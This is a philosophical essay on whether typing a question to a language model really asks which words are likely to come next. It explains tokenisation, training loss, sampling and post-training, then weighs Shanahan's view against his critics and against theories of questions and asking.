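# Is Next-Token Prediction a Way of Answering Questions? What Is Really Being Asked of a Language Model

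## What does a language model compute when someone types a question?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one, and people use them largely by asking questions. Someone who types "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" gets the answer Neil Armstrong, and would ordinarily say that they had asked about the Moon. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that, in an important sense, they are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the text that people have written. Critics have replied that this description could also fit people, who may produce their sentences by predicting words too. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know roughly what the program does, which involves only a little mathematics.

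### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The mathematician Geordie Williamson, in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with "never" whole and "echidna" in three pieces (ech, id, na). Developers usually build the list of tokens with a compression procedure that starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies the procedure to the string "abcababc", where two rounds of merging shorten eight symbols to three. On English text, it produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

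Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is usually written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Most current models do this with a transformer, a kind of neural network. It turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that combine information from different places in the text, and converts the result into probabilities. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities.

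One way to estimate these probabilities is to count which words follow which in existing text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did something close to this in 1948. In Williamson's retelling, Shannon opened a book at random, read until the current word turned up, and wrote down the word that followed it. One result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which makes sense for two or three words at a time. Counting fails for longer contexts because almost any long stretch of text is new. Williamson searched Google for the three words "tickled an echidna" and found no instance. So a model has to learn in training how to assign sensible probabilities to the words that follow text nobody has written before.

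Training starts with random parameters and a huge collection of documents. At each position in a document, the model outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which linguists call surprisal. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.62 gives a penalty of 0.48, a probability of 0.03 gives 3.51, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy loss. The program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower this loss.

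This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 70 of every 100 documents with a certain opening continue with "Neil" and the other 30 continue with "Buzz". If the model gives "Neil" probability p and "Buzz" the rest, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. A model that gave "Neil" 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39, even though 0.99 would be a better figure if the aim were to name the right astronaut.

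Matching the text can still take a lot of work. Williamson's example is a proof in an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol missing. Anyone can see that the symbol should name a point, but only a reader who follows the geometry and has the previous page can be nearly sure which one. Williamson concludes that a system very good at prediction must have some sort of understanding. The example alone supports the weaker claim that the loss on such a passage stays high unless the model somehow extracts the information a geometer would use.

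### From one token to a whole answer

One example is Shanahan's prompt, "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| First token | Probability | Possible second token | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil | 0.62 | Armstrong | 0.98 | 0.608 |
| an | 0.12 | American | 0.70 | 0.084 |
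| the | 0.08 | American | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| born | 0.05 | in | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Buzz | 0.03 | Aldrin | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| all other tokens | 0.10 | | | |

The last column applies the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(Neil Armstrong | prompt) = p(Neil | prompt) × p(Armstrong | prompt, Neil) = 0.62 × 0.98 ≈ 0.61

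To produce a reply from these probabilities, the software around the model has to pick tokens. The simplest method is sampling. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. Ten runs of the Moon prompt might return six continuations that open with "Neil Armstrong", one with "an American astronaut", one with "the American astronaut Neil Armstrong", one with "born in Ohio in 1930", and one with something odd. The Ohio continuation is true and grammatical, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a name. The chance that at least one of the ten runs opens with "Buzz Aldrin", the second person to walk on the Moon, is about one in four.

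A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of "Neil" from 0.62 to about 0.94. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so all ten runs open with "Neil Armstrong". Baptista and colleagues point out that this greedy method can miss the most likely reply as a whole, because a less likely first token is sometimes followed by much more likely ones. Checking every reply is impractical because a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows 10^40 replies of ten tokens each.

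A language model that works one token at a time also gives every complete reply a definite probability. By the chain rule, that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token in the reply, including the end marker. The opening "Neil Armstrong" has probability 0.61. If the end marker then has probability 0.10, the two-word reply on its own has probability of about 0.06, and the rest of the 0.61 belongs to longer replies that open the same way. Similarly, the 0.62 for "Neil" is the total probability of all complete replies that begin with "Neil". *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes the general point that next-token probabilities and probabilities for whole documents are two ways of writing the same distribution, and that the training that best fits one best fits the other.

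Writing a text from left to right can be much harder than writing it in any order. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program free to work in any order could choose two primes, multiply them, and then write the sentence. A model that works from left to right has to factor the product, which becomes infeasible once the number is large enough (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that factoring is hard). Cao and Vempala also proved a more encouraging result for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. Minimising the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size gives a model whose next k tokens no checking program of limited size can reliably distinguish from real text. The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, which may not happen in practice. Still, it explains how training on single tokens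 can teach a network patterns that span many tokens.

### A base model and a bare question

Developers call a model with only this training a base model. Shanahan's prompt suits a base model well because it is an unfinished sentence whose natural completion is a name. But chatbot users type questions, and in ordinary documents the words after a question often don't answer it.

The journalist Kelsey Piper tested this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), using the base version of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880". The answer is Rutherford B. Hayes, but GPT-2 continued the phrase as if it came from the middle of a history book, describing a nonexistent president who was the first "to resign under fire" and who "was elected to Congress in 1887". When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter",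 GPT-2 continued that too, with a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents.

Piper calls GPT-2 a very weak predictor, so the invented history is poor evidence about what a large base model would write. GPT-2's failure to reply at all is better evidence, because the loss is computed the same way for questions and instructions as for any other text. A stronger base model would be better at predicting what follows a question or instruction, which might be an answer, a second question or the rest of an exam paper.

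### From the model to the assistant

One remedy is to add text before the question without changing the model's parameters. Shanahan describes a hidden prefix that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, then gives two sample exchanges, one about the sum of 2 and 2 and one about Einstein's birthplace. The software adds the user's question, then the agent's name and a colon. In a document with that layout, the most likely next words are an answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Askell and colleagues used fourteen sample conversations for the same purpose in 2021. The model computes the same function as before, but the "text so far" is longer, and the user wrote only the question.

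Developers no longer rely on prefixes alone but also change the model's parameters in post-training. They first continue training with the same loss on a much smaller set of texts, such as conversations in which questions get good answers. Then they have the model produce replies, score them with human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Piper argues that the resulting chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A post-trained model still produces a probability for each possible next token, and software still picks one, so Piper's claim goes too far as a description of the output. But Piper is right that the training target has changed, because training on scores raises the probability of replies that the developer's raters or checks approve of, whether or not such replies were common on the internet.

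Even after post-training, the company that runs a chatbot usually still places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai website's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Instructions from different parties can conflict, and OpenAI has published a "chain of command" for deciding which ones should apply.

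Assistants now also write before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user, a habit that OpenAI instils by reinforcement learning, which is training on scored attempts. Mechanically the chain of thought is more tokens. Once the software has picked them they join the text so far, and the probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the reasoning texts r that might have come first:

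p(answer | question) = Σ p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

The extra text should make little difference to the Moon question. It matters more for a multiplication such as 347 × 28, which Marks and colleagues use as an example of what prediction can require. The product, 9716, is hard to produce directly but much easier after a line stating that 347 × 20 = 6940 and 347 × 8 = 2776.

With Astra, outside programmers can also no longer observe simple sampling or get figures like those in the table above. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, offers no setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, and it tells developers to remove any temperature setting and any request for token probabilities.

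To use a search tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues predicting from the longer text. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, so a correct reply about a later event has to draw on text that the user or a tool supplied, unless it is a lucky guess. Even the reply to the Moon question may depend on a web page the software fetched a few seconds earlier.

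People call this whole arrangement a "language model", which Shanahan finds confusing in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). Strictly, the model is only the function that takes in tokens and returns a distribution over the next one. The assistant that people talk to is a product that combines a post-trained model with hidden instructions, a conversation format and tools. For example, Anthropic gives two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to systems with identical parameters but different safeguards.

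The assistant's replies also present a character, a helpful speaker who says "I". Marks and colleagues call this speaker "the Assistant" and compare it to a character in a story that the model generates. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the reply included the phrases "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which suit a human speaker like those in the training text but not a mathematical function or a software product. The wording fits their account, although the model could also have picked it up from articles about nutrition, and they say they are unsure how complete the account is. Someone who types the Moon question is using the product and, as far as they can tell, talking to the character, but Shanahan's claim about what they are really asking is about the function.

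## Why would anyone say that we are really asking for likely words?

Shanahan's paper is largely about vocabulary. People who talk with a chatbot soon describe it in the words they use for each other, such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks", and Shanahan worries that they will then expect from it what they would expect from a person. He recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the program works. He reaches his claim about what we are really asking by doing this with a few very simple prompts.

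Shanahan's view draws on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom language makes sense only as part of what people do together. Children learn to talk among people who share a world with them, and adults rely on that shared world whenever they chat, send an email or give a lecture. A language model does not learn language this way. Shanahan accepts that getting text from a model is a way of asking it questions, but he thinks the question is always how a given piece of text might continue.

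### Three prompts

Besides the sentence about the first person on the Moon, Shanahan uses two prompts. "Twinkle twinkle" gets the reply "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" gets "the Shire", Frodo's homeland in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. He says that with all three, we are really asking which words are likely to come next. I will call this the continuation question.

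A user would judge the three replies differently. "Neil Armstrong" is right because of something that happened on the Moon in 1969. "The Shire" is right because of what Tolkien wrote. "Little star" is right only in the sense that the rhyme goes that way. For all three prompts, though, the model computes probabilities for the next token. Shanahan thinks users should remember this because the differences matter to anyone who acts on a reply. He notes, for example, that there is no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in the English county of Surrey.

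He is right that the job is the same each time, but that doesn't mean the model processes the three prompts in the same way internally. Novels, nursery rhymes and encyclopedias continue differently, so a model that predicts all of them well probably has to detect which kind of text it is continuing. The examples show that the description "computes the next token" leaves out the difference between fact and fiction, but the model may still represent that difference.

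Shanahan words the continuation question in two ways. When he introduces it, he asks what is likely according to the model's own statistics. In the three examples, he asks what is likely given the distribution of words in public text. Only the second version is much like an ordinary question, with right and wrong answers. A model can be wrong about public text, for instance by giving "Buzz" a higher probability than the documents warrant, but it can hardly be wrong about its own statistics.

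His wording also varies between examples. He grants that "on one level" we are asking for the lyrics of the rhyme or testing the model's knowledge of Tolkien's world, but he doesn't say anything similar about the Moon question. In the Frodo example, he also imagines that you are the model's developer, who presumably knows what you are really asking. Most people who type a question about the Moon are not developers. If it matters what the asker knows, the developer example doesn't show what these people are asking.

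### Alice asks Bob, then BOT

Most of the paper is about who or what gives the answer. In its example, Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system with a language model at its core, and gets the same answer. She could reasonably say that both of them knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing for Bob and BOT.

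Bob understands that Alice asked the question and that his reply will affect what she believes. He has some idea of what she already knows and why she is asking. His reply therefore has communicative intent, which is a speaker's aim to affect what a particular hearer believes or does by saying something. Bob can also check whether he is right by looking in a book, asking someone who knows the region, thinking it through or arguing it out with his friends.

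BOT consists of a language model, a hidden sample dialogue and some software that takes turns with the user. According to Shanahan, it has no communicative intent and does not know, in any meaningful sense, that a person asked the question or will read the reply. Alice can still say that BOT "knew", much as people say that a phone thinks they are in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance: explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Shanahan finds it harmless as long as everyone understands that it is shorthand, as they do with phones, but he fears that people will be misled when the subject is a chatbot.

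Shanahan is willing to allow that the model knows which words are likely to follow which, but he denies that this amounts to knowing facts. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". He illustrates the difference with the rhyme. A person can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

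The rhyme shows that knowing a sequence of words differs from knowing a fact, but not that knowing one rules out knowing the other. A geography teacher knows both that Burundi is south of Rwanda and how the sentence about Rwanda usually ends. Unlike the rhyme, that sentence states a fact, and knowing the fact could help a predictor get the words right.

Shanahan considers the possibility that training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, because such mechanisms are the best way to predict text. He answers that the mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words the model predicts. The bare model cannot check its words against an external reality or consult other speakers. He adds that an encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but "Wikipedia knew that" would be a figure of speech.

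The reason he gives doesn't fully support this conclusion. A model that can't check anything can't correct itself by looking, but its output can still track a fact, meaning that the output would have been different, in the right way, if the fact had been different. If someone else had been first on the Moon, newspapers and books would have named that person, and a model that learned from them would probably give that name. Wikipedia tracks the location of Burundi in a similar way, through its editors. A bare model could track the truth in this indirect way and still be unable to recognise a particular false sentence as false. We need experiments to find out whether it contains anything that separates true sentences from merely common ones, because the training task alone can't settle that.

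Shanahan is less sure about reasoning than about belief. Logic doesn't depend on what the sentences are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. So a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. But he holds that someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is asking which words are likely to come next, not telling the model to carry out a deduction. He would fully trust a bare model's arguments only if someone examined its workings and found a mechanism whose steps followed the logic of the problem, as the steps of a theorem-proving program do.

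### What Shanahan means by "really"

Shanahan limits the claim in a footnote that appears in every version of the paper. When he asks whether something "really" has a property, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. He isn't assuming that there is a metaphysical fact of the matter.

His distinction between the bare model and the system around it also limits the claim. In his view, it makes no sense to say that the bare model has beliefs, whereas saying so of the whole dialogue system makes sense but is false for one as simple as BOT. Talk of belief becomes less misleading as engineers add search tools, images or a robot body, though each addition raises its own doubts. For instance, a system that labels a photograph "a dog" may be responding to the kennel in the picture rather than the dog.

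Shanahan revised the passage about asking between versions of the paper. In the December 2022 version, he introduced the three prompts by stressing that predicting likely words is what language models "really do". Two months later he replaced that sentence with a paragraph distinguishing the model from the system. He wrote that the bare model has a precise mathematical function, and that we can speak of what it "really" does in this sense. In the February 2024 journal version, he added the phrase "at the level of its underlying operation" and replaced "in an important sense" with almost the same words in the "Twinkle twinkle" example. By then he had also dropped the first version's statement that a sequence predictor could not "even in principle" have communicative intent.

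The new phrase is an improvement, because "in an important sense" leaves readers to guess which sense is meant. But the new phrase also brings the claim closer to a description of the machine, so it is less clear what the claim has to do with the person typing.

### From what it computes to what we ask

Shanahan doesn't set out his argument in steps. With the qualifications included, it seems to go like this:

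1. When someone gives a bare language model a prompt, the model computes how likely each token is to come next, and that is all it does.
2. It does this whether the prompt concerns the real world, a novel or a nursery rhyme.
3. What we are really asking a system is the question that its underlying operation answers.
4. So when we give a language model the sentence about the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow it.

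The first two lines describe how base models work, and nobody in this dispute denies them. Line 3 goes from what the model computes to what we are asking it. Shanahan never states this step, but without something like it, we can't infer what we are asking from how the model works.

The comparison of Bob with BOT doesn't show that we are really asking for likely words. Even if BOT has no beliefs or communicative intent, and so can't answer Alice in quite the way Bob does, she may still have asked them both the same thing. In discussing the Socrates prompt, Shanahan sets aside the worry about access to the world and still concludes that we are asking for likely words, so that conclusion must rest on something else.

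Line 3 is doubtful as a general rule. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms, and it shows us the height of a column. But someone who looks at it wants to know how cold it is, and it would be odd to tell them that they were really asking about the height of the mercury. It would be less odd if the thermometer hung in direct sunlight, because then the height would mislead them about the air temperature. Shanahan's remark about Surrey is a warning of this kind. It is a good warning if the model's replies depend on which words are likely and likely words are sometimes false, whether or not line 3 is true.

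### Why stop at tokens?

The most direct reply to Shanahan came from the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They quote the journal version's statement that many tasks "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and they take Shanahan to hold that a language model is just a next-token predictor. They leave aside whether models understand meaning, which they point out is a different issue, since a word predictor might in principle understand words, and parrots presumably don't understand words but aren't word predictors either.

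They think it matters a lot whether a chatbot "just" predicts words. If it does, it is hard to see how anyone could blame it for a biased answer, whereas we hold an adviser or an answerer of questions to other standards. For example, "Buzz Aldrin" is a mistake if the chatbot is answering the Moon question, but a text predictor should sometimes produce that continuation if some documents contain it.

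Grzankowski and colleagues first argue that the reduction need not stop at tokens, because the machine is doing a great deal of linear algebra. If that is what the model really does, then by line 3 of the argument, a person who types the Moon question is really asking for the result of an enormous calculation. Nobody is tempted to say this, so anyone who stops at tokens needs a reason to stop there.

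People who say we are really asking for likely words point to the model's history. Its developers trained it to predict tokens, and the arithmetic was only a means to that end, so "next-token predictor" describes it better than "number cruncher". But if training history decides how we should describe the model, later training must count too, and it may justify a description that goes beyond predicting tokens.

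The objection works against line 3, because a computer has many levels of operation and the phrase "underlying operation" doesn't specify which one. Shanahan could answer that he has other reasons for choosing the token level. Engineers can rearrange the arithmetic or run it on a different chip without changing the function from tokens to probabilities. The token level is also the one at which his warning is informative. Users who hear that a chatbot produces likely words have some reason to expect it to repeat popular errors, but hearing that it does arithmetic wouldn't help them predict where it will go wrong, since a weather forecast involves arithmetic too.

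That is a good answer, but on that answer Shanahan would be choosing a description because it is useful for keeping people alert to errors. Someone with another purpose, such as finding out who walked on the Moon, may do better with the description "it answers questions".

### Play-Doh and WD-40

On one influential view, a thing's function is whatever its makers designed it to do. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds. It would now be wrong to call Play-Doh a wallpaper cleaner that people happen to play with.

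WD-40's makers, by contrast, developed it to displace water from machine parts, hence the "WD". Many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust, but as far as the three philosophers can tell, the company has not altered the basic product to improve it for either use. So they call it "just a water displacer", even though it lubricates well. A new use gives a thing a new function only if somebody also redesigns it for that use.

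They then argue that language models are like Play-Doh because post-training redesigns them for a new use. It aims to make a model answer questions, give advice and tell jokes to people's satisfaction, so the model is now more than a predictor.

This is a strong point about the assistants most people use, which have all gone through post-training, but it doesn't apply to the base model in Shanahan's three examples. Someone who gets a base model to answer questions by putting a clever prefix before them is using it in a new way without redesigning it, as people do with WD-40. By their own test, then, Grzankowski and colleagues should agree with Shanahan that a base model is just a next-token predictor.

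For post-trained models too, Shanahan holds that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that produced it, so he could treat the developers' aims as a side issue. He would also amend the continuation question to ask for likely words that human raters would approve of. He illustrates this change with an invented politician called Boris Frump. How much the amended question differs from the ordinary one depends on what the raters approve of.

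A language model's function may determine how we should judge its output, but it can't determine on its own what the person at the keyboard was doing. Both sides, however, try to infer what we are asking from the nature of the thing we ask. Someone who sprays WD-40 on a squeaking hinge is trying to lubricate the hinge, whatever the product's proper function is. Similarly, a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to the station has asked for directions, even if the passer-by turns out to speak no English.

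### Baseball, baking and genes

The other argument in the 2024 paper is that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" explains too little. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives advice on baking. Both work by predicting tokens, so that can't explain why the baseball model is good at naming the pitchers who threw no-hitters (games in which the opposing team failed to get a hit) in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we also have to mention the network of associations among tokens that each model has learned, which they call "token network mapping".

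The example counts against the slogan "it just predicts the next token", but not against Shanahan's fuller description. The obvious explanation is that one model learned from writing about baseball and the other from recipes. His description already covers this, because his continuation question is which words are likely given how words are distributed in a certain body of writing, and different writing makes different words likely.

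Shanahan also accepts that models learn elaborate structure. He calls the distribution a model represents "unimaginably complex", and says that a model could not solve new problems by cutting and pasting fragments of its training text. He thinks a large model may acquire a fairly general ability to complete patterns. For example, if a prompt shows "brink, brank" turning into "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" turning into "spluffy", the likely continuation for "crick, crack" is "cruck", which need not have appeared in this role in the training text.

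Grzankowski and colleagues support their argument with a comparison from biology. On the gene's-eye view, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics pointed out that this view handles some cases badly, such as genetic elements that spread by making extra copies of themselves and often disrupt the rest of the genome in the process. To understand these cases, biologists have to consider selection both among the elements and for genomes that work as a whole. David Hull, a philosopher and biologist, therefore distinguished replicators, the units that pass on copies, from interactors, the units that deal with the world and so succeed or fail. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to the larger units that genes help to build. Knowing that a model assembles its text one token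 at a time isn't enough to explain how the finished text fits together.

They also draw a mathematical parallel between reinforcement, which makes a successful response more frequent in a learner, and selection, which makes a successful type more common in a population. The parallel fits post-training, where replies are scored, better than the original training on existing text.

The comparison also fails where the biology is most persuasive. In the genetic cases, an account that considers only competition among genes omits a force that changes the result. A token-level account of a language model omits no such force, because the token probabilities and the sampling rule already determine how likely every possible reply is. It does leave a different gap, since it doesn't explain why the probabilities are what they are.

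Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make the point about explanation more carefully in *Deflating Deflationism*. They set two conditions for a low-level account of behaviour to make a higher-level one superfluous. The accounts must compete, so that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other, and the low-level account must be the better of the two. Most people think we can explain what a person does both by their neurons and by their reasons. Anyone who says that a model isn't reasoning because it is only predicting tokens must therefore either say something similar about people and neurons, or explain why models are different.

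They also observe that "next-token prediction" covers a huge range of tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" can be arithmetic, and finishing a syllogism about Socrates can be logic. If the way to find the likely word is to work out what follows from the premises, then asking for the likely word and asking for the conclusion can be compatible. Shanahan drew the opposite lesson from the syllogism. The token description is also too general to predict much, since it fits whatever the model writes. The claim that a model can work out what other people believe is riskier, because it implies success on other tests of the same ability and could turn out to be false.

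Shanahan could answer the challenge to say why models are different from people by pointing out that Bob can look things up and argue with Alice, while BOT can't. This difference in ability remains at whatever level we describe them. He could add that a model may not use logic to solve a task we interpret as logic, and the 2025 paper allows that a model may fail to learn reasoning from its examples. But these answers concern whether BOT knows or reasons. They don't show that we aren't asking about the Moon just because BOT predicts tokens, since we can be asking about the Moon and BOT can be predicting tokens in the same exchange.

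### How Shanahan's view has moved

In October 2024, Shanahan gave a talk in Oxford on how to describe language models. According to Storrs-Fox, in *Write Up*, the talk began with the idea that low-level descriptions such as next-token prediction do not seem entirely adequate for chatbots, while psychological ones risk making them sound too human. Shanahan proposed saying instead that chatbots play the roles of characters who believe and want things. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam asked where playing a role ends and doing the real thing begins, and suggested that chess computers really play chess.

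A month later, Shanahan published a short note rejecting the reductionist view his critics had found in his paper. He wished he had written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it, and he had not meant words such as "really", "literally" and "just" to carry metaphysical weight. His statement that language models don't literally have beliefs is shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He added that the bare model is "hardly an interesting case".

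The note is about belief, and the Moon prompt doesn't come up in it. If we translate the old claim in the same way, it becomes roughly that it isn't always appropriate to say, without a caveat, that we asked the model who first walked on the Moon. His critics could probably agree with that. It is much weaker than the claim that we are not really asking about the Moon, and it no longer depends on line 3 of the argument.

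To show what a simple chatbot lacks when it comes to belief, Shanahan imagines someone asking whether the pot over there is full or empty. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, but the chatbot can't. He thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, where people change what they say after finding something out. The need for caution in applying the word to AI systems lessens gradually as they gain the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a body.

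He went further in a keynote at a philosophy conference in London in May 2026. The rough transcript in ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) seems to have been translated into Chinese and back into English, so his exact words are uncertain. The gist is that he is now less reluctant to use the word "belief" for current models, and attaches fewer conditions to it. This follows from his earlier writing. BOT could not look anything up, but many of today's assistants can search the web and revise an answer based on what they find, so BOT is no longer a fair stand-in for them.

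He had also become more willing to speak of "understanding", because researchers had traced how a model adds two numbers and found a method that was strange but worked. In 2022 he had reminded readers how models work in order to discourage such language. His footnote on "really" allowed for either outcome, since its only test was whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more.

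## What is it to ask a question, and what settles which question was asked?

Everyday English uses the word "question" for three different things: a sentence such as "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?", the meaning of that sentence, and the act of asking. In *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote (2025) calls the sentence an "interrogative", keeps "question" for its meaning, and uses "asking" for what a speaker normally does with the sentence.

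A person can have one of these without the others. "Which human being set foot on the Moon before anyone else?" is a different sentence that expresses much the same question. Someone who says "Is the Pope a Catholic?" uses an interrogative to point out something obvious. Shanahan's prompt, "The first person to walk on the Moon was", isn't an interrogative, though a person can ask something by typing it. We therefore can't tell from grammar whether that person asked about the Moon or about likely words. To tell, we need to know how the two questions differ and what makes it true that somebody asked one of them.

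### What would count as an answer

Philosophers and linguists usually tell questions apart by their answers. Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, proposed that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it, where a proposition is something that can be true or false. In Hamblin's system the word "who" stands for the whole set of human beings. Putting each of them in turn into the rest of the sentence produces a set of propositions, and that set is what the question means:

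Moon question = {x was the first person to walk on the Moon : x is a person}

The set contains the proposition that Neil Armstrong was first, but also that Buzz Aldrin was and that Queen Victoria was. The last two are false answers to the Moon question. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is true and isn't an answer to it at all. We can write the continuation question in the same way:

Continuation question = {w is the most likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" : w is a string of words}

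The two sets share no members. A question's answerhood conditions are what a reply must say to count as an answer to it. Questions with different answerhood conditions are different questions.

Hamblin didn't give a general test for which responses belong in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* illustrates the problem with "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" Hamblin's theory admits the reply "Paul is coming", but doesn't explain what is wrong with "only Paul and Nina are coming" or "some girls from my class are coming". The partition theory in Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) has a clearer standard. It divides all the ways the world could have been, which philosophers call possible worlds, into groups that don't overlap. Two worlds belong in the same group if the complete true answer to the question is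 the same in both.

To see how this works, suppose that only Armstrong or Aldrin could have been first, and that only their names could be the likeliest continuation in public writing. That leaves four possibilities:

| | "Neil Armstrong" is likeliest | "Buzz Aldrin" is likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong was first | texts right | texts wrong |
| Aldrin was first | texts wrong | texts right |

The Moon question separates the top row from the bottom row, and the continuation question separates the left column from the right. Someone who learns only the column still doesn't know the row.

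Groenendijk and Stokhof also think people ask questions to fill gaps in their information, so whether a reply answers a question depends partly on what the asker already knows. "The commander of Apollo 11" answers the Moon question for someone who knows who commanded Apollo 11, but not for someone who needs a name. A user who is already sure that public writing is right about the Moon landing has ruled out the two cases in which the texts are wrong. In the two that remain, knowing the column is enough to know the row, so telling this user which words are most likely also tells them who walked on the Moon.

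I think this explains much of the appeal of Shanahan's claim. A user who trusts the texts can treat an answer to either question as an answer to both. But if the user starts to suspect that the texts repeat a mistake, a fact about words no longer settles what they wanted to know.

### What makes it an act of asking?

On what Habgood-Coote calls the default view, someone who asks a question expresses an attitude towards it, such as curiosity, aims to get an answer, and directs the hearer to provide one. In the philosopher John Searle's version, asking is a kind of request, while in the logician Lennart Åqvist's version, it is a command to the hearer to see to it that the speaker knows the answer.

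The default view fits an ordinary chatbot user well. They don't know who was first on the Moon, they want to find out, and they type the question to get a name. They usually aren't curious about word frequencies and may never have heard that a model computes anything like them. If we say they are really asking about word frequencies, we must either attribute to them a curiosity they don't have or give up the link between asking and wanting to know.

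The philosopher Lani Watson defines a question broadly, as an information-seeking act, in *What is a Question?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. She ran a survey about a day in the life of a teacher called Sarah and received over 5,500 responses. 95% of respondents said there was a question when Sarah asked her colleagues how many countries there are, 72% when she typed "local Edinburgh butchers" into Google for a friend, and 66% when she silently looked both ways before crossing a road. Watson concludes that a question needn't be an interrogative, or even be in words.

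Flamini (2026), in *On asking*, objects that this definition is too broad. In another of Watson's scenarios, Sarah asks a rude colleague what he thought of a suggestion in the minutes of a meeting, knowing that he hasn't read them. Most respondents counted this as a question. Watson explains this by saying that Sarah seeks information as a means of exposing him. Flamini points out that, by the same reasoning, Sarah seeks information as a means of being polite when she mutters "how are you" to a man whose health doesn't interest her. Yet most respondents didn't count that as a question. Flamini proposes instead that an utterance asks a question only if it aims to get the addressee to answer it.

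Flamini's version sorts these cases better, though 38% of respondents heard a question in the muttered greeting, so no definition will match everyone's intuitions. The dispute makes little difference for the Moon prompt. Flamini is willing to treat Google as a digital addressee, and on both accounts Sarah's search asks where the butchers are. It would be odd to tell Sarah that she had really asked which pages rank highest for "local Edinburgh butchers", even though a search engine works by ranking pages against the words typed. But a butcher who wanted to know how prominent the shop was online might type the same three words to ask which pages rank highest.

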